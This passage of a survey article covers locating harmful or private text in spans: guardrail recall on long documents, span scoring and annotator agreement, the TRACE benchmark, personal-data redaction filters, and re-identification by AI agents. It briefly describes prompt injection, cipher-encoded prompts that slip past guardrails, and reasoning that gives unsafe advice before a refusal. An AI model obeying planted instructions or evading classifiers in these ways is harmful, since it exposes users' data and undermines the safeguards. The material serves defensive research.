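| 4,096 | 44.3% | 22.2% |
| 16,384 | 64.2% | 29.7% |
| 32,768 | 75.5% | 34.9% |

The first row is high partly because the benchmarks include harmless texts that look dangerous. The increase down each column comes from the added Wikipedia text and is smaller than independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, the rise from 4 to 64 chunks in the 64-word column would lead to about 96% at 512 chunks, but the measured figure is 75.5%. False alarms probably cluster in certain models and documents. But Chen and colleagues had already removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a group of guardrails flagged, so ordinary documents could produce more false alarms than these did.

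### Harm that disappears in a long document

Reading the whole document at once leads to the opposite error. Chen and colleagues hid unsafe texts in harmless ones and tested 15 guardrail configurations. Average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words.

Classifiers miss more unsafe text in longer documents, mostly because of dilution, the shrinking share of the document that is unsafe. When a document was lengthened with copies of the unsafe text, which avoids dilution, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Position also matters. In prompts of about 16,000 words, recall was 31 percentage points lower when the unsafe text was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end.

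Dilution works through the model's attention. In the six models that Chen and colleagues examined, the share of attention on the unsafe text at the moment of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the document grew. When they restricted the models' view of long documents to the unsafe text, recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead showed the models an equal amount of random filler, recall fell to 24%.

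Some models' scores drop much less than others. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 84% to 69%, while ShieldGemma fell from 41% to zero, so a verdict on a long text does not necessarily fail.

Cutting the document into chunks prevents dilution but causes more false alarms. On Chen and colleagues' test, chunking with a size chosen to suit each document length raised average F1 from 65% to 82%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. Sharpening the attention of the parts of the model that pick out unsafe text gave an F1 of 76% and a false positive rate of 22%, but this method needs access to the model's internals.

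These tests favour chunking because the unsafe text is self-contained. In a long client file, a cut between the hot tub's temperature and Mei's medical advice would leave two harmless chunks. Overlapping chunks would help only if the two facts were close together.

### Maximum, average or smoothed scores

If a classifier gives each segment a score, the aggregation rule determines how much one bad passage counts. The table compares three rules on invented documents of 500 segments. The smoothed score is the highest average over any five neighbouring segments.

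| Segment scores | Maximum | Average | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.99, the rest at 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Five neighbours at 0.90, the rest at 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum flags the first two documents. The average flags neither, because hundreds of harmless segments pull it below the threshold. Smoothing flags only the second, which is right if the single high score in the first document is a mistake. But if that segment gives out the landlord's account number, smoothing misses a real breach. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

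The average is more useful for the third document, where every segment is slightly suspicious. An operator who set a threshold of 0.1 on the average would catch that document and miss the other two. The best rule therefore depends on whether the operator expects a single disclosure, a sustained passage or weak signs throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried averaging their activation probe's output over more than 16 tokens, and more attacks succeeded than with 16. Their training method also beat two based on the highest score so far, including the gradual version that Sharma and colleagues had used. Sixteen tokens is roughly a dozen words, though, and harmful answers about weapons are usually much longer. A filter for account numbers or passwords would need to average over fewer tokens or not at all.

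### What linked spans can represent

Supporters of spans can answer some of these objections by marking several spans and recording how they relate. Piano and colleagues already do this in a simple form when they mark "church" as the target inside "steal from a church". In the bank conversation, a link from "$8,140" in the reply to "my landlord's balance" in the prompt would show the reviewer whose money it is. For the spa booking, a detector could link Mei's name, the temperature and the medical limit, so a reviewer could check three short phrases instead of reading every page.

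Links alone aren't enough to determine whether there is a problem. Zhou and colleagues sorted their 150 kinds of conflict by the reasoning each requires. For 38, the reader only has to look up a fact and connect it to the right person or item. Another 57 involve quantities, such as the temperature of the water, and 55 involve changing states or versions, such as which instruction applies after an update. For those 112 kinds, the spans can supply the evidence, but a rule or model still has to do the calculation or work out which version applies.

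Linked spans also can't supply meaning that is absent from the words. "Funny how the fridge empties whenever the interns are in" implies that the interns steal food, but none of its words mention theft. A detector could mark the whole sentence and label it "accuses a group of theft", but only if the designers had included that label. If the model wrote its own labels, each would be an explanation attached to a span, and the explanation could be wrong even if the span was right.

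## How well people and models agree on spans

Suppose two annotators look for the improper request in the bank email. One marks "read me my landlord's balance" and the other marks "my landlord's balance too". Both have found the request, but their spans share only three of the six words they cover together. Whether this counts as agreement depends on the scoring rule. The scoring rule also affects how accurate a model appears when it is trained on one annotator's spans and tested against the other's.

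### One prediction, several scores

If a detector returns a span of 30 characters that contains the true span of 20, its score can be anything from 0 to 1:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The boundaries differ | 0 |
| IoU | 20 / 30 | 0.67 |
| Character F1 | 2 × 20 / (20 + 30) | 0.80 |
| IoU with a pass mark of 0.5 | 0.67 is above 0.5 | 1 |

Character F1 treats each character as a separate item. For any single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank predictions in the same order. When precision is 20/30 and recall is 20/20, F1 is 0.80 and IoU is 0.67, so two papers can report these different scores for the same result.

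Agreement scores also depend on whether overlap is measured in words or characters. In *ToxiSpanSE*, Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) built a detector for toxic language in code reviews, where programmers comment on each other's work. In a comment containing "it sucks horribly", one annotator marked "sucks horribly" and the other only "sucks". The IoU of those two spans is 0.50 in words but 0.36 in characters, because "horribly" is the longer word. Sarker and colleagues count words because, they argue, a single character has no toxic meaning.

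Exact matching can penalize a partly correct span more than a missing one. Under the rule of the 2003 named-entity recognition competition, a detector that returns "my landlord's balance" instead of "read me my landlord's balance" makes two errors, a false positive and a false negative. A detector that returns nothing makes only one. Developers who tune a model for this score therefore reward it for leaving out spans whose edges are uncertain. This matters less for names, which usually have clear edges, than for threats or requests, which often don't.

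Partial credit removes that incentive but can create a worse one, to predict very short spans. *Mycelium* (2026) compares scoring rules for hallucinations (unsupported statements in AI-written text), including one that gives full credit to any prediction lying inside a true span. In a stress test, predictions of one character per span got a perfect score under this rule, although they covered only 3.1% of the marked text and had an IoU of 0.031.

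A rule like that could still suit a tool that only has to direct a reviewer to the right sentence, but redaction needs a stricter one. If a filter masks the first five characters of the account number "4471-2093", its character F1 is 0.71, but the last four digits are still readable.

Character scoring can miss errors in nested spans, such as the target "church" inside "steal from a church". If the scorer merges all the marked characters into one set, a detector that marks the whole phrase loses no points for missing the target. To test nesting, the scorer has to compare each labelled span separately, which makes the test harder. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) calls exact matching "notoriously stringent" when the span, the category and the sentiment must all be right. If each part is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, all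 three are right only 51% of the time. Scoring location and label separately shows which part failed.

### The toxic spans competition

The largest public test of span detection for harmful text was a competition held in January 2021. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues organised it and describe it in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). They took posts from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting service that closed in 2017, and kept those that most raters had found toxic. New raters then highlighted the words that made each post toxic. The final dataset had 10,629 posts, and 91 teams submitted valid predictions.

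The best team reached a character F1 of 70.83%. It combined three systems based on BERT and marked a character as toxic if at least two of them did. Two of the systems tagged words as entity recognisers do, and the other predicted where spans begin and end. The median team scored 67.58%, and a list of words that often appear in toxic spans scored 64.98%.

The word list came so close because most toxic spans in the training data were single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". Longer spans were rarer, depended more on context and were harder for systems to mark. Many systems also left out small words like "of" in "piece of crap". Marking only "piece" and "crap" scores a character F1 of 0.82 but isn't an exact match.

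Posts with no marked words caused the most trouble. Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, count 485 among the 7,939 training posts, or 6.1%. The share in the test set was 19.7%, according to *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023). A system scored 1 on such a post if it marked nothing and 0 otherwise. A system that never marked a word would therefore have scored 19.7%, well above the organisers' random baseline, which scored 12.22%.

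This rule makes the winning score hard to interpret. The best system's average on posts with spans could be anywhere from 64%, if it got every post without a span right, to 88%, if it got all of those wrong. Many teams reported extremely poor results on posts without spans, so the true average is probably closer to 88%.

Some of these posts are toxic as a whole, such as a complaint that newcomers from another city are ruining the local culture. Others lost their spans when the organisers combined the raters' marks, keeping only the characters that a majority had marked. If three raters chose three different phrases, no span was left.

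In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) released a dataset of about 11,000 posts from the same source as the competition data, with three raters per post. About 5,000 of these posts have no majority span. In the competition data, which had between two and seven raters per post, under 9% of posts have none. Because the posts are so similar, differences in how the two projects collected and combined marks probably explain much of this gap.

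A few teams trained a classifier on whole-post labels instead of marked spans, then estimated how much each word contributed to its output. The best of these systems used BERT with SHAP, a method for making such estimates, and scored 59.87%. Verdict models can therefore help locate spans, though not as well as the word list did. The score doesn't measure whether the words they identify caused the verdict.

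A model that gives better verdicts does not always mark spans better. In the 2022 experiments, BERT separated toxic from harmless posts better than an older kind of network, with an AUC of 96.1% against 90.9%. But when the researchers used each model's attention to pick out the toxic words, BERT's F1 was lower, at 49.1% against 57.7%.

### How consistently people mark spans

Raw agreement between annotators is misleading, because most of a text is usually unmarked. Suppose two people each mark 10 characters of a 100-character post, and 5 of those characters are the same. They agree on 90 characters, 85 of which neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

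kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark a random tenth of the post would agree on 82% of characters, so kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, compares observed with expected disagreement and can also give partial credit for overlapping spans.

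The competition's organisers calculated kappa for each pair of raters on each post and averaged the results. The average was 0.61 on an initial 35 posts and above 0.55 on every later sample of up to 1,000 posts. The organisers consider this reasonably high for such a subjective task.

Much of the disagreement about spans comes from disagreement about the verdict. For the 2022 dataset, five people marked 87 posts that earlier raters had found toxic. A majority of the five considered only 51 of the posts toxic, and all five agreed on only 31. People who see nothing wrong with a post mark no spans in it, so kappa rises when the calculation leaves such posts out.

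Few projects measure both kinds of agreement on the same texts. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau did so in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), hiring students to label 11,498 texts from existing toxicity datasets. The table compares their results with those from other datasets, including the Urdu data in *MUTEX* (2026).

| Texts | Agreement on verdicts | Agreement on spans | Span measure |
|---|---|---|---|
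| Merged toxicity datasets | 0.56 | 0.55 | Alpha, partial credit |
| Civil Comments, all 87 posts | – | 0.48 | Kappa, characters |
| Civil Comments, 51 majority-toxic posts | – | 0.55 | Kappa, characters |
| Civil Comments, 31 unanimously toxic posts | – | 0.65 | Kappa, characters |
| Code-review comments | – | 0.81 | Alpha, words |
| Urdu sentences | – | 0.82 | Kappa, words |

Atil and colleagues' agreement figures for spans and verdicts are similar, but the conditions favoured the spans. The students marked spans last, on texts they had already labelled toxic, and by then only three of the original six students remained. The span measure also gave partial credit. In a third of the marked texts, the span was the whole sentence, so there was no boundary to disagree about. Agreement on verdicts is not very high either, at 0.46 to 0.64 in three earlier datasets that Atil and colleagues list.

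The code-review figure shows how well annotators can agree in a narrow field with detailed instructions. Two of the researchers marked the spans using a written rubric, and many of the spans are familiar swear words. They disagreed at least partly on 928 of 3,757 comments, or about a quarter, but alpha stayed high because most of the words in those comments were easy to agree on.

People often agree on where a span is but disagree about how far it extends. *Mycelium* scored one annotator's hallucination spans against those of the others. In 376 cases, the annotator's spans lay strictly inside the combined area the others had marked, and both sets had the same number of separate spans. For these cases, the average IoU was 0.503 but the exact-match F1 was 0.032.

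The choice of reference also changes the score. Across the whole dataset, an annotator's exact-match F1 was 0.288 against the text that most of the others had marked, and 0.071 against the text that any of them had marked. Competitions use different references. The hallucination contest described in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) computed IoU against the text that a majority of annotators had marked. A newer contest in the same series, described in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), computes it against every character with a score above zero.

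Both contests also preserve the annotators' disagreement instead of settling it by vote. They measure the correlation between a system's confidence at each character and the annotators' marks. In the newer contest, each character's reference score combines all the annotators' judgements, so a system does best when its confidence reflects how much they agree. A safety tool could use such scores to shade a disputed phrase more lightly than an obvious threat.

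### Models against people

Atil and colleagues tested models on both tasks. The first row below shows two small models they retrained, RoBERTa for verdicts and SpanBERT for spans. The other rows show general language models from 2024 and early 2025 that received only instructions.

| Model | F1, verdicts | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa / SpanBERT, retrained | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.65 |
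| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The models' verdict scores are nearly identical, but their span scores range from 0.33 to 0.70, so an operator who chose a model by its verdicts would learn almost nothing about how well it marks spans. The larger Llama model did badly mainly because it marked too little, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.22. Adding one worked example to the instructions improved both Llama models' spans, so part of the problem was that the instructions alone didn't show how much text the annotators would mark.

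A model's span score needs to be compared with the score people get against each other, rather than with a perfect 1. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) makes that comparison for translation errors. Measured by overlap, human annotators reached an F1 of 0.45 with each other, and four language models reached 0.30 or 0.31 with the humans, about two-thirds of the human score.

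When several spans are defensible, two competent annotators can mark different ones and both be right, so low agreement with people doesn't always mean that a model is wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared models with skilled annotators on translation errors, propaganda and descriptions of data. Agreement was only moderate, but the models made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers did.

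### TRACE

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of whether guardrail models can point to the unsafe words. It tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, final responses and the reasoning that some AI models write before they answer. That reasoning can be unsafe even when the answer is not. In one example, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security, and the model describes ways to do it in its reasoning, then refuses in its response.

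Wu and colleagues sampled 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. The unsafe ones cover nine risk categories and ten attack strategies. Four models answered each prompt: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. After dropping incomplete outputs, the researchers had 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and response. About 46% of the reasoning texts and 45% of the responses were unsafe.

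Three larger models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, then labelled every text and quoted evidence for each label. The majority label became the reference. Wu and colleagues kept a quotation only if it came from a model that had voted with the majority and appeared word for word in the text. Human annotators took over when no quotation met both conditions.

Reasoning was the hardest material to judge. The 18 guardrails had an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on responses and 66.3% on reasoning. Even good models did poorly on encoded prompts, such as those in a Caesar cipher. On those prompts and the outputs that followed, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a guardrail from Alibaba, scored 48.4% on prompts, 38.9% on reasoning and 35.2% on responses. Marked spans in an encoded prompt would be little help to a reviewer, since they are unreadable until someone decodes them.

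Only three families of guardrails produced explanations: Octopus, YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with the reference quotations. The table gives F1 for verdicts and token F1 for evidence, both in percent.

| Model | Verdict: prompt | Verdict: reasoning | Verdict: response | Evidence: prompt | Evidence: reasoning | Evidence: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
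| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 13.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| Octopus-14B | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 13.3 |

The best model scored 84% to 88% on its verdicts and 12% to 15% on its evidence. Wu and colleagues conclude that current guardrails have difficulty extracting the evidence for their judgements. That may be true, but the scoring would produce a large gap even if guardrails extracted evidence well.

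The explanations are free text, and the references are quotations. Token F1 treats each as a bag of words, ignoring order and position:

token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in explanation + words in reference)

If the reference for the bank email is "read me my landlord's balance", a guardrail might output, "The user asks for private financial information about another person." This explanation is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. A fuller explanation might be, "The user asks the assistant to read me my landlord's balance, which would disclose another person's private financial information." It contains the whole reference but scores only 0.42 because it has 14 other words.

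Irrelevant explanations can also score above zero. If a 40-word explanation shares only "the", "to" and "and" with a 10-word quotation, the formula gives 12%, about what the tested models scored. So a score in this range doesn't show whether a guardrail found the problem and paraphrased it or missed it.

Harmless texts make the scores even harder to interpret, because no particular words make a text harmless. The full annotation instructions call for an empty evidence list when a prompt is safe, although one of the paper's examples has evidence marked for a safe prompt. When the reference is empty, any explanation scores 0.

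The reference evidence is also less certain than the labels. Most of the reference quotations came from three AI models. Human annotators checked 1,000 cases, and their labels matched the benchmark's with a kappa of 0.84. They also marked evidence, but Wu and colleagues don't give an agreement figure for it, so readers can't tell how a careful person would have scored on that part.

Finally, the verdict and evidence scores have different baselines. If 57% of prompts are unsafe, a program that flags every prompt gets a verdict F1 of about 73%, so a score of 88% is 15 points above that baseline. The evidence score has no comparably high baseline.

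Some of the gap between verdict and span scores is probably real. In one of *TRACE*'s examples, Octopus correctly labels the prompt, reasoning and response as unsafe, but its explanations don't identify the marked evidence. Atil and colleagues also found lower scores for spans than for verdicts when models had to return the words themselves, but the gap was 9 points for the retrained models and 12 to 45 for the others, compared with more than 70 in *TRACE*. Models retrained on REMEDy found most of its spans, with an F1 of up to 0.84. *TRACE* is good evidence that a verdict model's explanation is a poor substitute for a span, but it provides little evidence about whether a guardrail trained to find the words could do so.

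### What a fair test would need

A fair test would require every model to return exact quotations, with start and end positions in case a phrase occurs twice. It would give each model the same few examples, so that a low score doesn't just reflect a wrong guess about whether to mark a word or a sentence. It would include models built to return spans and exclude those that can't return quotations.

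At least three people would have to mark the reference spans in each text. Researchers could then score each annotator against the others, as *Mycelium* does, and use the result as a realistic ceiling. They would also need a floor, such as the score for marking the entire text or for using a word list. A word list came within six points of the winner in 2021.

The test should report results for unsafe and harmless texts separately, because a single average, like the competition's, mixes them together. On unsafe texts, it would measure how well the spans match, with one score for cases where the verdict is correct and another for all cases. On harmless texts, it would count how often the model marks anything. Reporting both IoU and exact match would also show whether a model marks the wrong passage or just ends the span a few words early.

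### The cost of labelling

None of these studies reported the cost of both verdicts and spans for the same texts. But in the way they collected labels, span annotators usually needed the verdict first, so marking spans added to the cost of whole-text labels. Sarker and colleagues, for example, started with 19,651 comments that already had labels and marked spans only in the 3,757 toxic ones.

The extra time therefore depends on how many texts need marking. Suppose, for illustration, that a verdict takes ten seconds and marking the spans takes another thirty. If 19% of texts need spans, as in the code reviews, total time rises by 57%. If half do, it rises by 150%. Marking innocent uses of alarming words, which seemed to help REMEDy's models most, raises the share further.

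Resolving disagreements takes additional work. Sarker and colleagues had to discuss 928 comments, many presumably over a word or two. Atil and colleagues trained their students in three rounds and paid them $10 an hour.

Language models are far cheaper than human annotators. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators* cites a price of about $0.55 per sentence for one person to do a similar task, marking opinions and what they refer to. Its own system, in which three models mark each sentence and another resolves disagreements between their annotations, costs $0.017 to $0.036 per sentence.

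Having people check the results reduces the saving, but it seems wise because models and people agree only modestly on spans. If checking a sentence takes a fifth as long as marking it from scratch, the check costs about $0.11, or three to six times as much as running the models.

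## Redacting a span or refusing the whole request

Redaction makes sense only if deleting the marked text removes the harm and leaves something useful. Redacting text that would still be harmful gives false reassurance, and the system might as well refuse the request if nothing useful would remain.

The bank email shows both problems. Masking the name and account number would protect Dana Reyes if the bank sent the email to an outside AI company, but it would leave the improper request in place. Masking the request would leave "Please [REMOVED] too", which gives the assistant nothing to do. The bank should refuse to read out the landlord's balance.

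| Content | Does removing it remove the harm? | Is the rest useful? | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Often, unless other details identify the person | Usually | Redact |
| Leaked passwords and keys | For new readers, if the whole secret goes | Usually | Redact, and change the password |
| Instructions planted in a document | If no working part remains | Usually | Remove them, and limit what the AI can do |
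| Abusive language | Sometimes | Sometimes | Depends on the message |
| Requests for dangerous knowledge | Rarely | Rarely | Refuse the dangerous part |

If a customer writes "My card is still blocked, you idiots", software can mask the last two words and staff can still deal with the complaint about the card. Masking "parasites" in "Immigrants are parasites" leaves no complaint to deal with, and readers can still guess what kind of word is missing. Redaction also suits threats poorly, because the person threatened may need the exact words as evidence.

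Masking "deadly poison" in "How do I create a deadly poison?" leaves a question nobody can answer, while masking only "deadly" leaves one whose answer could still be dangerous. Deleting a step from a harmful response isn't safe either, since the reader may be able to work out the missing step. But if a student sends ten chemistry questions and one is dangerous, the assistant can answer the other nine.

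### How three filters find personal data

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token. It has eight layers, and in each layer a token can attend to the 128 tokens on each side of it.

The filter relies heavily on nearby clues. In OpenAI's tests on invented sentences, recall for phone numbers was 92% when words such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, 57% when they came just after, and 32% when there was no clue. Recall also fell when a user introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later. OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few such examples. The filter also can't use a clue more than 1,024 tokens away, because each of its eight layers can pass information across at most 128 tokens.

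Rampart, a much smaller filter from the US government's National Design Studio, runs in the user's browser and removes personal data before the message leaves the device (Groot and Coristine, 2026, *Introducing Rampart*). Fixed rules look for structured data such as payment card numbers, which they check with a checksum, an arithmetic test that most mistyped numbers fail. A small language model then looks for names and street addresses. The browser replaces each item with a placeholder such as [SURNAME_1], keeps the original, and puts it back when the chatbot replies.

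According to National Design Studio's model card, *Rampart*, the model deliberately leaves some personal details in place because an assistant often needs them. It keeps the city, state and postcode and ignores dates, ages and incomes. Someone looking for affordable housing, for example, has to give an income and a rough location.

In the announcement, Groot and Coristine list phone, bank account and government ID numbers among the data that the rules handle, but according to the model card, the language model has to find these because they have no checksum. This matters because the model catches only about 68% of government-style ID numbers.

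hivetrace's encoder, which joins moderation with personal-data detection, also works alongside fixed rules. In the full system, the rules find emails, card numbers and tax numbers, so the model mainly supplies names and addresses.

On hivetrace's Russian test set, the encoder alone had an F1 of 0.5% for addresses because it returned the street, city and flat as separate spans, while the test set labels the whole address as one. After software merged the spans, F1 rose to 65.9%. Merging can also lower F1, as it did for a larger version of the encoder, which scored 83.1% on names alone but 52.3% in the full system.

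| | Privacy Filter | Rampart | hivetrace's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion (50 million per token) | 18.5 million | 147 million |
| Types of personal data | 8 | 20, including those found by rules | 32 in training |
| Builders' main result | 98.0% recall, 94.0% precision, by token | 98.4% of private terms removed | F1 of 75.7% for names, 65.9% for addresses |
| Stated limits | Unusual names, new password formats, fixed labels | Names in non-Latin scripts, combinations of details that identify someone | Long texts, testing only on synthetic Russian data |

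The results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the filters. All three test sets are largely synthetic, and much of Rampart's training data comes from the same collection as its test set.

### How the filters do on other text

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's model on 32 benchmarks without retraining it. F1 for names was 0.78 on a general synthetic dataset but 0.39 to 0.45 on customer-support, medical and legal text. On the medical questions, recall was 82% and precision 32%, so about two-thirds of the masked spans counted as mistakes.

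The real rate of needless masking is probably lower, because the medical and legal benchmark labels only the personal data of the person asking the question. A filter that correctly masks a relative's name therefore loses precision. When OpenAI retrained the filter on a tenth of the benchmark's training data, token-level F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962. This suggests that much of the original problem was a difference between the filter's and the benchmark's policies on what to mask, which retraining can fix.

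Uppala's results for other scripts also need careful interpretation. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian, but the benchmark uses names from encyclopedic text, and Privacy Filter is supposed to leave public figures' names unmarked. Even in English, its F1 on that benchmark was only 0.40. On OpenAI's own synthetic tests, its F1 was 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian.

Rampart has a clearer weakness with names in non-Latin scripts. National Design Studio put names from 15 naming traditions into the same five chat messages. Rampart found almost every name in the Latin alphabet but only 13.7% of those in other scripts, and only 2.4% of Russian names in Cyrillic. Its 98.4% average is therefore a very poor guide to how well it would work for a Russian speaker who types in Cyrillic.

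Leaked secrets, such as passwords and software keys, are well suited to redaction because a developer can still use a program or an error report without them. On a collection of code, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the tokens in secrets, with 75% precision. F1 for exact spans was only 0.62, partly because the filter often got the boundaries wrong. A boundary error is more serious for a password than for most text, since a few visible characters make the rest easier to guess. Masking too much can damage the code, and OpenAI warns that the filter may mistake harmless random-looking strings for secrets.

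### One missed identifier can be enough

If a filter catches a share r of identifiers and its misses are independent, the chance that it leaves at least one in a document with k identifiers is

1 − r^k

With 98% recall and ten identifiers, this is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

Misses matter much less for blocking than for redaction. A system that blocks any document in which it finds an identifier fails only if it misses all k of them, which happens with probability (1 − r)^k, where r is the chance of detecting each one. A detector can therefore be good enough for blocking but too weak for redaction.

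| Identifiers in the document | Redaction leaks at least one, 98% recall | Redaction leaks at least one, 99.9% recall | Blocking misses the document, 98% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.3% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | Almost never |
| 50 | 64% | 5% | Almost never |

If the detector mistakes an ordinary word for a name, redaction removes only that word, while blocking withholds the whole document.

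In practice, misses are correlated, because a filter that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it again. Leaks are therefore concentrated in fewer documents than the formula predicts, and those documents leak repeatedly. The correlation also makes blocking less effective. If a document's only identifier is a Cyrillic name that Rampart can't recognise, repeating the name ten times barely improves the chance of a block.

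Recall measured by mention is misleading when a document repeats a name. A filter that masks nine of ten mentions of "Dana Reyes" has 90% recall, but readers can still see the name. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) counts an identifier as hidden only if the filter masks every mention of it. Software can catch some missed mentions by searching the document again for every name it has already found.

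Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, measured leaks by document in 1,067 real police narratives. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision without seeing names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race, and the researchers had built a redaction tool, bc2, for this purpose. A stronger language model checked the redacted text for leaks, and the researchers corrected for its errors with a sample of human labels.

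| Method | Narratives with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, current version | 2.1% |

Privacy Filter's result is compatible with its 98% recall, though the two look very different. If each narrative mentioned forty names and misses were independent, a filter that caught 97.3% of names would miss at least one in about two-thirds of the narratives. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because Privacy Filter targets only the names of private people, while the test counted everyone's.

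bc2 asks GPT-4.1 to redact each narrative and keeps a list of the people it has already replaced, so that the same person always gets the same placeholder. Walia and colleagues found many of the first version's mistakes in the sample they later used to score the current one, and they acknowledge that its leak rate may be too low as a result.

### What redaction leaves behind

Redacting every name in a text may not hide a person's identity. Pilán and colleagues distinguish direct identifiers, such as a full name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. For example, gender, date of birth and postcode together identify between 63% and 87% of people in the United States.

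*Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) describes a benchmark of 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which annotators marked whatever a reader could use to identify a particular person. Quasi-identifiers make up 63% of the annotated text and direct identifiers only 4.4%. Annotators left the remaining third visible because it didn't put the person at risk. A filter that masks every date and place would therefore hide too much, and it could still miss an unusual job or a distinctive event.

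Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from 822 invented interviews based on real people's public web pages. The interviews contained no personal names. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then masked all the named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of interviews where agents had succeeded. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

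That figure doesn't estimate the risk to an ordinary person. The people in the test had described themselves publicly online, the sample contained only interviews that agents had already solved, and a test counted as a success if any one of several agents succeeded. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher because nobody had a list of the correct names.

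Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones roughly halved the agents' accuracy at identifying interviewees, but also makes the interviews less useful for research. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already found it in its searches. Wen and Li suggest a more targeted defence, in which a test agent tries to identify the person and its searches are used to decide which details to mask.

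Sometimes the information to hide is a trait, such as race, that other details can reveal. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a model could predict the arrested person's race after different kinds of redaction. Given two reports from the same county, one about a White person and one about a non-White person, the model ranked them correctly 82% of the time without redaction. This fell to 70% with the redactions California requires. Also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour, as bc2 does, reduced it to 63%. With only the basic facts that a prosecutor must know, such as the alleged offence, it was 53%, barely better than chance.

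These percentages assume perfect redaction, because the researchers removed clues from the prediction model instead of running it on redacted reports. They still show that a filter can follow the law exactly and leave in much of the information the law was meant to hide.

People also disagree about what to mask. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) labels some details as always sensitive and others as sensitive only in context, such as a phone number that is harmless in a public directory but not in a medical record. The study's 85 participants agreed with 89.4% of the redactions of always-sensitive details but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. No filter can satisfy everyone on the contextual details, so an operator has to choose a policy first.

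The replacement text can also reveal information. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared placeholders with realistic substitutes, such as a false name in place of a real one. In a small trial of 100 queries, a language model recovered 1.53% of the original values from text with placeholders and none from text with substitutes. However, a reader may mistake a substitute for a fact.

### Removing planted instructions

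In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent may read, such as a line telling it to forward the user's messages. Redaction suits these cases well because a document such as an invoice is still usable without the planted line. If the agent instead refused every suspicious document, an attacker could stop it from working just by planting such a line.

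Existing defences differ mainly in how much they cut:

- **Tokens.** *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) labels every token, deletes those it classifies as injected and joins the rest together. An operator can turn off the deletion and use detection alone. *PISanitizer* (2025) also removes tokens and is designed for long documents.
- **Sentences.** *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) starts from one suspicious sentence and adds suspicious neighbours, which makes it less likely that part of the instruction survives.
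- **The whole text.** *CausalArmor* (2026) has a language model rewrite the document, keeping only facts relevant to the user's request. The rewriting model has to read the planted instruction, though, and it could also change a fact.

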